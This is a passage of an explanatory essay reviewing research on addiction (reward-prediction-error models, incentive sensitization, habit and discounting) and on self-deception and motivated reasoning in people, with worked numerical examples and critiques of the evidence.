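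The floor causes a problem when something bad follows the drug. If the user takes the drug and immediately suffers a punishment worth −5, the ordinary part of the error is strongly negative, but the maximum is still 0.2, so the learned value rises anyway. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts* argues against this prediction because real animals give up a punished drug early in use and become insensitive to the punishment only after a long history of taking it. It proposes a model with several levels of control. The drug inflates the value of drug-taking at the level of habits, but a more abstract level, which controls behaviour early on, still responds to the punishment.

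The review *Disordered gambling* also objects that people become addicted to gambling, which should not happen if addiction requires a drug-induced burst of dopamine. Redish now regards the 2004 mechanism as one of several ways decision-making can fail, some of which need no drug.

### Testing the model

The model predicts that drugs should not show a phenomenon called *blocking*. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then begins to switch on a light with the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because it already expects the food and there is no error left to learn from. Consistent with this, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how dopamine neurons respond strongly when a reward follows a blocked cue on its own, since the animal did not expect one. A drug that always produced an error of at least D would make the rat learn about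 the light as well.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking in their rats. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues thought that cocaine was a poor test because it makes dopamine linger but inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the short bursts that signal the error. They trained 134 rats for ten days with either food or intravenous nicotine. Some rats received a first cue with the reward, while the others received it at unrelated times. Over four more days, all the rats received a second cue with the reward. They could then press two levers, one of which switched on the second cue.

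In the food groups, the rats for which the first cue already predicted the reward made 59% of their presses on that lever, and the other rats made 69%, which is the usual blocking effect. The nicotine groups made 57% and 55% respectively, so there was no sign of blocking. But 55% is barely above the 50% expected by chance, so the nicotine rats had hardly learned about the second cue even when nothing blocked it, and there was very little learning for blocking to reduce. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

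Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven nicotine-trained rats that had responded most to the first cue. These rats made 74% of their presses for the second cue, compared with 50% among the weakest responders. Food-trained rats showed no such difference. Redish calls this "exactly as predicted" for the minority of animals prone to addiction. The result is interesting, but seven rats are too few to be conclusive.

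Redish also reports a clearer failure of the 2004 model. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. In that model every further dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not show this. Redish suggests that most animals are only keeping the drug at a preferred level, and that the continual rise in value applies to the few that become addicted.

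Another prediction was better supported. If expecting a drug cannot cancel the dopamine surge the drug causes, an experienced animal should show two surges, one in response to the cue and one in response to the drug. Experimenters found both in rats taking cocaine, although the surges were strongest in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region central to motivation.

Long-term cocaine use may also damage the error signal for rewards other than the drug. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes recordings from rats that had given themselves cocaine. Their dopamine neurons responded weakly and with poor timing to unexpected rewards, and did not reduce their firing when an expected reward failed to come. A Mount Sinai study of people with cocaine addiction, with Rita Goldstein as senior author, also found a weakened response to unexpected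 rewards. This would make it harder for someone to learn that other activities are better than they thought, or that one of them is no longer rewarding.

Overall, the experiments are stronger evidence that drugs distort learning than that this particular equation is right. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still lists a persistently positive prediction error as a leading hypothesis about why drug cues become so powerful. But this cannot happen to everyone who takes the drug often enough, because only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids from a doctor for pain go on to use them problematically.

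### From learned value to "wanting"

Those figures come from Robinson and Berridge's *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). Their theory starts from the fact that people relapse months or years after they stop, long after withdrawal has ended. The 2004 model does not explain this. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a cue loses its value when the reward stops following it, so someone who has walked past his old bar for a year without going in should feel little pull towards it.

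The theory begins with *sensitization*, an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use. When a vulnerable animal takes a drug such as cocaine in separate bouts, later doses release more dopamine in the mesolimbic system than earlier ones. This system runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and related regions. Genes, sex, stress and the setting influence how strongly an individual sensitizes. The change persists for months or years after drug use stops.

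Robinson and Berridge hold that the extra dopamine produces *incentive salience*, a pull that a reward or its cue exerts on attention and action. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks because a person need not feel it as a desire. *Liking*, the pleasure of getting the reward, depends on other circuits. If this is right, and a drug makes the dopamine system more reactive, the drug's cues will pull more and more strongly on a user who enjoys it no more than before.

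The pull comes in spurts because cues trigger it. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, but begin to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination. Stress, excitement and hunger can strengthen the response to a cue, so a sensitized person can react more strongly to it today than yesterday without having learned anything new about the drug. This differs from Redish's model, in which each dose adds to a stored value.

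### Evidence that "wanting" and liking come apart

In the 1980s most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. On that view, sensitization would have made little sense as a cause of addiction, because a user whose pleasure grew with every dose could get the same enjoyment from less of the drug, but users rarely cut down for this reason.

Berridge and his colleagues measured liking by watching faces. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same. The researchers used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, and would have starved without help. But they still showed normal signs of liking when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. They also learned to dislike the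 taste after the researchers paired it with illness, so their facial reactions were not just a fixed reflex.

When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food or ate more of it without showing more liking. Licking lips over sugar is quite different from feeling euphoric on heroin, so the findings in people matter here. Human volunteers reported wanting rewards less but liking them as much when researchers suppressed their dopamine. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, gave normal ratings to the taste of milkshakes even when they had become apathetic about such rewards.

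In one study, experienced cocaine users could press one button for a very low intravenous dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons gave placebo and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was placebo, although they would not work for actual placebo.

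These users pursued a drug without feeling pleasure from it or knowing that they preferred it, which shows that something other than felt pleasure can guide the choice. The doses were far below street doses, so the studies do not show that ordinary users get no pleasure. The result also fits Redish's model, in which δ is a learning signal that can raise the value of a button without any enjoyment.

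Drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive urges in people who did not take them to get high. Before treatment, patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Some modern medicines stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may experience strong new urges, which in some lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Other patients crave L-dopa, a medicine from which the brain makes dopamine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. They do not like the medicine more than other patients do. In brain scans of such patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted it, but not with how much they liked it.

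Patients took these medicines to move properly, and the urges came afterwards, so it is hard to argue that a prior taste for pleasure explains both the drug-taking and the urges. The comparison still isn't a randomised trial. Most patients develop no such addiction, which again suggests that vulnerability plays a large part.

Wanting a drug can grow even when a person's liking for it doesn't fall. One study followed heavy drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. A critic of the theory objected that addicted people often still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge agree, and say the theory seemed to deny this because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline.

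The most extreme separation of wanting from liking comes from experiments on rats. Experimenters used light to activate cells in a rat's amygdala whenever it met a rod that gave painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches. The stimulated rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant. When the experimenters instead paired the stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. Few human addicts are probably in quite this position, but the experiment shows that an animal can "want" something it does not like at all.

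How hard a rat works for a drug is a less reliable measure of "wanting" than these studies might suggest. Rats that choose saccharin over cocaine will still press a lever many more times for cocaine when each reward takes more presses than the last. Redish suspects that the two tests engage different decision systems. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* gives a simpler reason, that cocaine is a stimulant and makes a rat do more of whatever it is doing, including pressing a lever. When researchers made 23 rats wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the stimulation to wear off, the number of presses the rats would make for a dose of cocaine fell to about the number they would make for a drink of sweetened water.

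### Does the theory cover opioids?

Most of the original evidence for sensitization came from studies of cocaine and amphetamine, which act on dopamine directly. Some researchers, including Aldo Badiani and David Nutt, doubt that dopamine plays the same part in addiction to heroin and other opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it does, but also present the opposing case at length.

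The finding that is hardest for them to explain comes from brain scans. People addicted to heroin felt euphoric after receiving 50 mg of it intravenously, but the scans detected no dopamine release. A second study by the same group repeated the result and found no dopamine release when people expected heroin, either. Both people and rats also prefer different surroundings for the two kinds of drug, tending to take heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places.

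Robinson and Berridge reply that the heroin users were on methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe as a substitute for heroin, and had taken it only 24 hours earlier. In animals, tolerance can hide sensitization for days or weeks after heavy use. They also point out that the scans are insensitive. The scans measure how much of a radioactive tracer dopamine displaces from its receptors, and in an experiment with amphetamine, dopamine rose by 44% for every 1% of tracer displaced. Morphine displaced 8 to 9% in healthy volunteers who had used opioids before. If the same ratio holds for opioids, their dopamine rose by roughly 350 to 400%.

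They also cite many studies in which pictures and other cues for opioids provoked craving in users and activated the nucleus accumbens and connected regions. The theory predicts this pattern, though brain activity in a scan does not by itself show that the response has grown with use. Some experiments found no such craving, and the proposed explanation is that being in a hospital or laboratory can suppress it because users have never taken drugs there.

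Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make most negative results compatible with the theory. Researchers who fail to find sensitization may have tested too early, in the wrong place or with an instrument that wasn't sensitive enough. A convincing test would require scanning opioid users weeks after their last dose, in a setting they associate with the drug.

The disputed scans are still good evidence that dopamine is not pleasure. If heroin did produce euphoria without releasing dopamine, the theory may not extend to heroin, but its claim that dopamine is separate from liking looks stronger. The morphine study also supports that claim, because the volunteers with the largest dopamine response reported less of a high.

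### Withdrawal, habit and impaired control

For much of the twentieth century, the standard view was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to escape withdrawal. In *opponent-process theory*, a drug produces a pleasant reaction, and the body then produces an unpleasant one that restores balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction becomes stronger and lasts longer, so the user feels less pleasure on the drug and worse without it. George Koob and colleagues later connected the unpleasant reaction to stress chemicals in a region around the amygdala.

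This theory describes many users of alcohol and opioids well, and Redish reports evidence that the emotional crash after a dose helps to drive further use. Related models also predict quite precisely how often rats press a lever for cocaine at different doses, by assuming that the rats are trying to keep the drug at a preferred level. The theory does less well with cocaine users, whose withdrawal is often mild and short, and with people who relapse without distress. Robinson and Berridge add that withdrawal may also increase "wanting". If so, it could drive drug-taking both through distress and through "wanting", and an observer could not easily tell the two apart.

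Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins emphasize habit. Redish explains the standard test with a rat that presses a lever for cheese. The experimenter makes the cheese unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. The rat will then stop pressing if it was doing so because it expected cheese, but will carry on if pressing has become a habit. Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol appear to speed up the shift from acting for an expected reward to acting out of habit.

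Support for the habit theory is weaker in people. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021) write in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* that human studies have not convincingly shown that habit dominates. An addicted person often has to find money, locate a seller and negotiate a purchase under difficult conditions, which takes planning. Everitt has proposed that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality, but Robinson and Berridge observe that this comes close to saying the person intensely wants to act. The changes that the two theories describe may also happen together. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, rats that had repeatedly been given cocaine pressed a lever more when they encountered a cue for reward, while untreated rats did not. The cocaine also made the rats' behaviour more habitual.

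In a third group of explanations, the urge may be ordinary but the restraint too weak. Heavy drug use can impair the frontal brain regions that people use to weigh consequences and restrain themselves, and some people have weak self-control before they take any drug. Addicted people also tend to discount future rewards steeply. In the usual formula, a reward of size A after a delay of d days is worth A/(1 + kd) now, where k measures impatience.

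If a dose is worth 50 today, staying clean is worth 100 in five days, and k = 1, a person values staying clean at 100/6 ≈ 17 today and chooses the dose. Ten days earlier, the same person would have valued the dose at 50/11 ≈ 4.5 and staying clean at 100/16 ≈ 6.3, and would have chosen to stay clean. This reversal can happen without a false reward signal. In several studies, people who practised imagining specific future events discounted less steeply and used fewer drugs, which is what we would expect if impatience contributes to addiction. Robinson and Berridge accept that weak control matters but argue that it doesn't explain why the urge that needs restraining is so strong.

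Redish later came to think that all these accounts may be right, each about different people. One smoker may overvalue cigarettes because of how nicotine affects his learning, another may smoke out of habit after a meal, and a teenager may smoke because he wrongly believes it makes him attractive. Redish therefore calls addiction a symptom with many possible causes. This seems the most sensible reading of the mixed evidence, although a theory that allows many causes is hard to prove wrong.

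### Which evaluator the drug exploits

Early drug use is often, roughly, a way to cheat one's own pleasure meter. The user wants a high reading, and the drug gives him one without the food, company or achievement that would normally produce it. Plenty of people take heroin for the euphoria, and Redish's model gives the drug an ordinary reward r for this reason, alongside the D that expectation can't cancel.

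The idea that addicts maximise pleasure does not explain the compulsive stage. The drinkers in the ten-year study wanted alcohol more over time but did not like it more. If they had been maximising pleasure, their desire should not have grown while their pleasure stayed constant. The cocaine users who pressed for a dose they could not detect felt no pleasure from it.

The evaluator that best fits this evidence steers a person towards some things and away from others before he has them. In Redish's model it consists of learned values, and in Robinson and Berridge's theory it is the "wanting" that cues trigger. Its target is how much good a thing will do the person, which normally includes the pleasure he will get from it. A sensitized user's "wanting" therefore overestimates even the pleasure the drug gives him. He may be able to notice this by comparing how strongly he was drawn to the last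 dose with how much he enjoyed it, but noticing it does not reduce the pull when he next meets a cue.

A person may take a drug for euphoria, but he doesn't take it to make the sight of a lighter hard to ignore. The stronger "wanting" is a side effect, as it was for the Parkinson's patients. So he exploits this evaluator by accident, even though he takes the drug deliberately, and the stronger "wanting" then drives him to seek more.

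Relief from withdrawal is an exception to this account. Someone who injects heroin each morning to stop feeling ill is right that it makes him feel better, though it also keeps him dependent on the next dose.

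## Self-deception and motivated reasoning

A drug still works on a person who knows exactly what it does, but a false belief should stop comforting him once he knows it is false. Yet people often hold on to comforting beliefs despite good evidence against them, and they seem partly responsible for doing so.

### Two puzzles

Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). A liar believes that a claim is false and tries to make someone else believe it. If the liar and the victim are the same person, he has to believe and disbelieve the claim at the same time, which is known as the *static* puzzle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* gives the example of a man who deceived himself into thinking that he was the world's next Proust. On the traditional model, he would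 also have to believe that he was not.

The *dynamic* puzzle is that a lie works only while the victim doesn't know the liar's plan, but someone who sets out to deceive himself knows the plan.

Most philosophers think self-deception is too familiar to deny, though a few have concluded that it is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who says that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. She rushes off when her teacher tries to speak to her after class, and she ignores an email headed "your class performance", which she dreads opening. If she simply believed that she was doing well, she would have no reason to avoid the news.

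### Does it take an intention?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson kept the comparison with lying by proposing that the mind is divided. Someone can hold two contradictory beliefs without ever putting them together, as long as some boundary separates them. On this account, Ellen's belief that she is failing gives her a motive to believe that she isn't, so she has to keep the first belief while hiding it from herself. Other philosophers have proposed deeper divisions, in which one part of the mind has its own beliefs and plans and deceives the rest.

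Critics see little reason to believe in such divisions except that they solve the puzzles. A division over time is less mysterious. An official who has broken the law could destroy the records, forge a diary and count on forgetting what she did. A year later, having forgotten, she could read the diary in good faith and conclude that she is innocent. She would have carried out a plan to deceive herself without ever holding both beliefs at once. But most self-deception involves no such delay. A philosopher can go on thinking that her article is excellent even while she reads an accurate and damning rejection letter.

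In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) argues that self-deception doesn't require a plan to deceive oneself. On his account, a person deceives herself if her wishes bias how she treats the evidence, this leads her to a false belief, and the evidence she had better supported the opposite view. For example, Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties because she badly wants this to be true and so misreads the signs. She never has to believe that her daughter has difficulties, or intend to hide it from herself. Mele later added that such a person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and mistakenly considers her reasoning sound.

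José Luis Bermúdez objected that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them, and that an intention would explain why wishes distort beliefs only some of the time. Mele replies that people guard against whichever mistake would harm them more. For example, Josh loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its makers don't exploit farmers. He loses little if he is wrong, so weak evidence satisfies him. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he could lose his credibility by making the same mistake, so he would look harder even though he hoped for the same answer.

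Fearing one mistake more than another may also lead people to believe things they don't want to be true. A jealous husband, for example, may become convinced of an affair on scant evidence because he dreads looking a fool more than he dreads making a false accusation.

Mele has more trouble explaining people who behave as if they know the truth. In an example by the philosopher Amélie Rorty, a cancer specialist called Dr Androvna denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters hinting at her departure. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to explain this. That is plausible for the will, since a sensible person might draw one up if she had a one-in-four chance of dying. It also means her behaviour can't show whether she suspects she has cancer or secretly believes it, since either would lead her to do much the same things.

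### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Neither Davidson nor Mele explains why people would have such a harmful habit. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that it helps them lie to others. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that a liar who believes his own story doesn't show the signs of conscious lying, doesn't have to keep two versions in mind, and can plead good faith if he is caught. Their answer to the static puzzle is that a person's unconscious memories and attitudes can differ from the conscious ones.

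*Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, a 2019 experiment with 83 students, found a lower mental load in students induced to deceive themselves than in those who deceived others. In unpublished work that the Yale Daily News reported, the psychologist Michael Norton found that salespeople who deceived themselves about their products were better at selling them, but sales fell later, when customers discovered what the products were like.

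Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, accepts the theory when there are other people to fool, but thinks its supporters apply it too broadly. Pinker argues that a false belief counts as self-deception only if the person also holds the accurate one somewhere. Pinker also doubts that people need false beliefs to motivate themselves, since someone who should take more risks could act at lower odds of success while still judging those odds correctly.

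### How a wish becomes a conclusion

To deceive themselves, people have to get past their own sense of whether a belief is justified. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed a large body of experiments and concluded that people adopt a belief they want to hold only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. *Motivated reasoning* is the bias that results when they gather or weigh evidence for that case in a way that favours the belief. They usually don't notice the bias, though Cusimano (2023) gives reason to think that people sometimes recognise it and approve.

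The bias begins with which evidence a person looks for. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others to believe that extraversion was, then asked them to recall memories that showed which they were. Students led to value introversion recalled introverted memories first, and recalled more of them.

Kunda suggests that a wish may affect only which question people ask themselves. A student who would like to be an introvert asks herself, "Am I introverted?", and then looks for examples that fit, as people do with any hypothesis. People with no stake in the answer do this too. When researchers asked people whether they were extraverted, those people recalled more extraverted behaviour than people asked about introversion. Nearly everyone has memories of both kinds, so people tend to answer yes to either question.

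Next, the person weighs what she has found, and she demands less proof of a welcome conclusion. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only if the article described the danger as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. In a later experiment by Sherman and Kunda, readers with something to fear from a study's findings listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated each part of the method as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones, so they had evidently read it carefully.

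The last step in reasoning is to stop, which Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues call "freezing." They argue that what people want affects when this happens. Someone can stop once she reaches an answer she likes, but keeps going if she dislikes it. Kunda agrees but thinks that wishes also change which considerations come to mind, as the introverts' memories suggest.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this last step in 1992. In their first study, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Decision Science News recounts that when they disliked him, they stopped after a few cards. In another study, people used a paper strip to test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary yellow paper, which never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some people that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and others that it meant they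 had the deficiency. Those with the bad result took about half a minute longer to accept that the test was complete. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than a fifth of those with the good result.

People still can't make themselves believe just anything. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith got people to tell someone that a dull task was very enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards these people rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a typical rating of −0.45 from people who hadn't told the lie. They had talked themselves into finding it only mildly pleasant.

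Much of Kunda's evidence came from experiments like Festinger and Carlsmith's, which now look less secure. According to the theory behind them, people who freely choose to argue against their own views should change those views more than people who have little choice. In the largest test so far, which Sleegers (2024) discusses in *When replication fails*, 39 laboratories tested this prediction on 4,898 people and did not find the difference. The result doesn't bear on the work on memories or caffeine, which used other methods, but nobody has tested that work on a similar scale.

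### Beliefs as something to choose

Economists describe the pull between comfort and accuracy as a choice. Suppose that the evidence gives a student a probability *p* of passing an exam, and let *q* be the probability that she comes to believe. She picks *q* to make

s·q − (c/2)(q − p)²

as large as possible. The number *s* is the comfort she gets from each unit of confidence. The second term is what her error costs her, for example because she studies too little. It depends on the gap between her belief and the evidence, *q* − *p*, and on *c*, which measures how expensive such a gap is. She gains from raising *q* until a little more comfort is worth exactly what a little more error costs, which happens when s = c(q − p). Her chosen belief is therefore

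q = p + s/c.

If *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, she believes she has a 0.7 chance of passing. The extra confidence gains her 0.02 in comfort and loses her 0.01 through mistakes. If the stakes double, so that *c* is 1, she puts her chance at only 0.6.

The first step away from the truth does almost no harm, since moving a belief from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.001 in comfort and loses only 0.000025. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker built a much more general model on this idea in 2005. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer when they act on false expectations, but a little optimism still leaves them better off.

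As an account of how people think, this raises the dynamic puzzle again. To choose 0.7, the student has to know that the evidence supports 0.5, and it is unclear how she could then believe 0.7. Brunnermeier and Parker don't explain how she does it, but Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole do, by spreading the deception over time. In their model, a person who receives bad news can make himself less likely to remember it. If he later remembers no bad news, he feels more confident, which helps him persist with a worthwhile task that he might otherwise abandon for lack of willpower.

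Someone who tends to forget bad news may know this about himself, which limits how much forgetting can raise his confidence. Suppose he gets bad news half the time and remembers it on only 40% of those occasions. When he recalls none, the chance that there was none is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.63. He would be certain there was none if he trusted his memory completely, and would stay at 0.5 if he knew that he always forgot bad news. Forgetting therefore works well as self-deception only if he doesn't know how often he does it. As Pinker would point out, his confidence is also a roundabout remedy for weak willpower.

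Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, propose a different division, in which one mechanism selects what a person does and says, and a second draws conclusions about the person from those actions and words, much as an onlooker would. In their experiment, financial incentives led people to make self-deceptive judgements in a simple sorting task, and their confidence benefited most when they deceived themselves moderately. This fits the reasoning about blank memory, since a signal that a person always sends himself soon carries no information.

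### Cold water, answer keys and fading bad news

People also send themselves such signals with their bodies. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could stand it, exercise, and then do it again. Before the second attempt, the students heard that one of two types of heart goes with a longer life. Some heard that people with the healthier type can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and the others heard the reverse. Students could get a better result by changing how long they held out, but this would not change which type of heart they had.

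Twenty-seven of the 38 students shifted in the direction that meant good health, but only nine of the 38 admitted on an anonymous questionnaire that they had tried to. Two of those nine concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with 20 of the 29 who denied trying. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky's interpretation was that the students had deceived themselves into believing that they did not try to influence the result. The pattern fits this well, because the students could take comfort from the result only if they overlooked their own effort to produce it. However, some of them may have shifted without trying to. A student who already assumed that his heart was healthy would have expected the cold to feel easier, or harder, and that expectation may have changed how it felt.

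Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer found a similar effect in 2010 in a different task, where people tracked dots on a screen and believed that their speed revealed their intelligence. People fooled themselves when the researchers described their performance in vague terms but not when they received exact figures, as Kunda's account would lead one to expect.

Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, gave people a short test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. Many evidently looked, because they did better than people without the answers. The group with the answers then expected to do just as well on another test that clearly had no answer key. They kept overestimating themselves even when it cost them money. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* reports another finding,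 that people know they sometimes cheat but don't foresee that they will be fooled by the result.

This may not be self-deception in the strict sense. The Yale Daily News notes that demonstrating that would require showing that someone believes his score reflects his intelligence and also knows that he cheated. A person who glances at an answer and thinks "I knew that" may never realise he cheated, because it is easy to mistake recognising an answer for having known it.

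The effect also wears off. In a follow-up, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) had people take further tests without the answers. Their predictions slowly fell to realistic levels, but rose again after another chance to cheat. People gave more weight to flattering feedback than to feedback about their real ability.

Two of the researchers on both papers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, have since faced accusations over false data in other work, which both deny. According to Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in papers Gino co-wrote, all three of her co-authors on the follow-up say she did not collect its data. Independent groups have used the method in other studies, including the study of mental load and *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* (2019), in which 47 people estimated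 numbers of dots. These studies are small and adapt the original to other questions, so a large, close replication would be worth more than several of them.

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) tracked beliefs over a longer period. People took an intelligence test in groups of ten, then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. The feedback therefore depended heavily on chance. Someone who ranked fifth had about a 40% chance of learning that at least two of the three had beaten them. Zimmermann asked some people soon afterwards where they thought they ranked, and others a month later.

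People adjusted their opinion of themselves sensibly after both good and bad news when they were asked soon afterwards, with no detectable difference between asking immediately and asking after 15 minutes. A month later, the good news still raised their opinion of themselves, but the effect of the bad news had faded. They also remembered the bad news less well. The asymmetry shrank when Zimmermann paid people for accuracy, just as the student's belief in the economists' formula falls towards the evidence when *c* increases.

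Not every study finds this pattern. In *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021) gave people feedback on their verbal and mathematical skills and brought them back a week later. Men were more optimistic than women at first, and much of that gap remained after the feedback, especially among people who had received bad news. Coffman and colleagues judged that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well. A week may be too short for bad news to fade, or the fading may depend on what the test measures. Zimmermann's study was careful, but we can't yet assume its result holds in every setting.

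### Bias, or different starting beliefs?

Much of what looks like wishful thinking could come from unbiased reasoning. In most surveys, far more than half of drivers rate themselves as better than the typical driver. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra showed in 2011 that this need not involve any bias. In a simple example, half of all drivers are good and have a 10% chance of an accident each year, and the other half are poor and have a 30% chance. After a year, 80% of drivers have had no accident, and each of them can correctly conclude that he is probably in the better half, with a chance of 0.45/0.80, or 56%.

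The same goes for people who look for flaws in unwelcome research. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a policy works and thinks that half of all studies are sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 50% of the time. She now reads a study that finds that the policy fails. Given her beliefs, a sound study had only an 18% chance of finding this (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while a flawed one had a 50% chance. The probability that this study is sound therefore falls from 50% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or 26%. If it had found that the policy works, the probability would have risen to 62%. She is therefore right to be much more skeptical of the study she disagrees with. The study still lowers her confidence in the policy from 90% to 79%.

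This undermines the simplest reading of a well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Each side was more critical of the study that went against it, and came away more convinced than before. The reader in the example would not become more convinced after seeing one study of each kind, but Benoît and Dubra have argued that in more complex settings people can do so without bias. Ditto and Lopez's experiment with the strips has the same weakness as evidence of bias. Most students are healthy, so one who gets a bad result from a strip of paper has good reason to test again.

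Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply the objection to research on politics. Researchers usually vary whether a piece of evidence suits a person's party and measure how the person judges it. But evidence that suits someone's party usually also agrees with what they already believe, so the experiment can't show which of the two affected their judgment.

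To rule out existing beliefs as the explanation, a researcher has to change what people want without changing what they believe. Klein and Kunda did this with a history quiz. Everyone saw the same man get a perfect score, and chance decided whether he would be their partner or their opponent in a later game. His future partners thought he was better at history than his future opponents did. Compared with the future partners, the future opponents also attributed more of his success to luck and thought the average student would do better on the quiz. Knowing that he would be an opponent gave them no information about his knowledge of history, so beliefs they already held can't explain the difference.

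Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, instead weakened the motive. They had some people affirm a source of self-worth unrelated to capital punishment, then read evidence against their own view of it. These people found the evidence more persuasive than those who read it without the affirmation. The affirmation should not have changed how an unbiased reasoner judged the evidence.

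*Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* describes a more tightly controlled test of the same idea. The experiment varied only how much a task mattered to people's self-image, keeping the spread of their starting beliefs about their performance the same. People interpreted feedback more optimistically when the task mattered more, and those who received bad news also played down the task's importance.

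Zimmermann's experiment also avoids this objection, but for a different reason. The people he asked early and those he asked late had, on average, the same starting beliefs and the same feedback. Ordinary forgetting would explain why feedback fades, but it doesn't easily explain why only negative feedback does. So the bias is real despite the objection, though smaller than the older studies suggested. Two people judging the same evidence differently isn't enough to show it.

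### Looking for flaws or leaving them alone

A person exploits his own evaluator in the full sense only if he looks for its errors. Most of the people in these experiments did something more passive. Zimmermann's participants took in the bad news, then let it fade from memory. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to be objective did not stop them from judging unwelcome research too harshly. Asking them how they would have judged it if the results had gone the other way did stop them. These people were able to correct their judgement but hadn't thought to check it in that way.

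But wishing a finding were false can also make someone search for objections to it. Kunda suggests that she may ask in turn whether the method is faulty, whether the researcher is incompetent and whether the results are weak. Suppose the finding is sound, and each question has a 20% chance of turning up an objection that seems good but isn't. One question will mislead her 20% of the time, and five will do so 67% of the time if the chances are independent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). She wants a convincing objection, but when the finding is sound, all the convincing ones are bad. The optimizer's curse applies to arguments just as it does to recipes, and a cleverer person is more exposed to it because she can think of more questions. Kunda suspects that high stakes can make this worse, because people work harder to justify what they hope is true. This is the reverse of what the economists' formula predicts,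 and when Kunda wrote, no serious experiment had set the two motives against each other.

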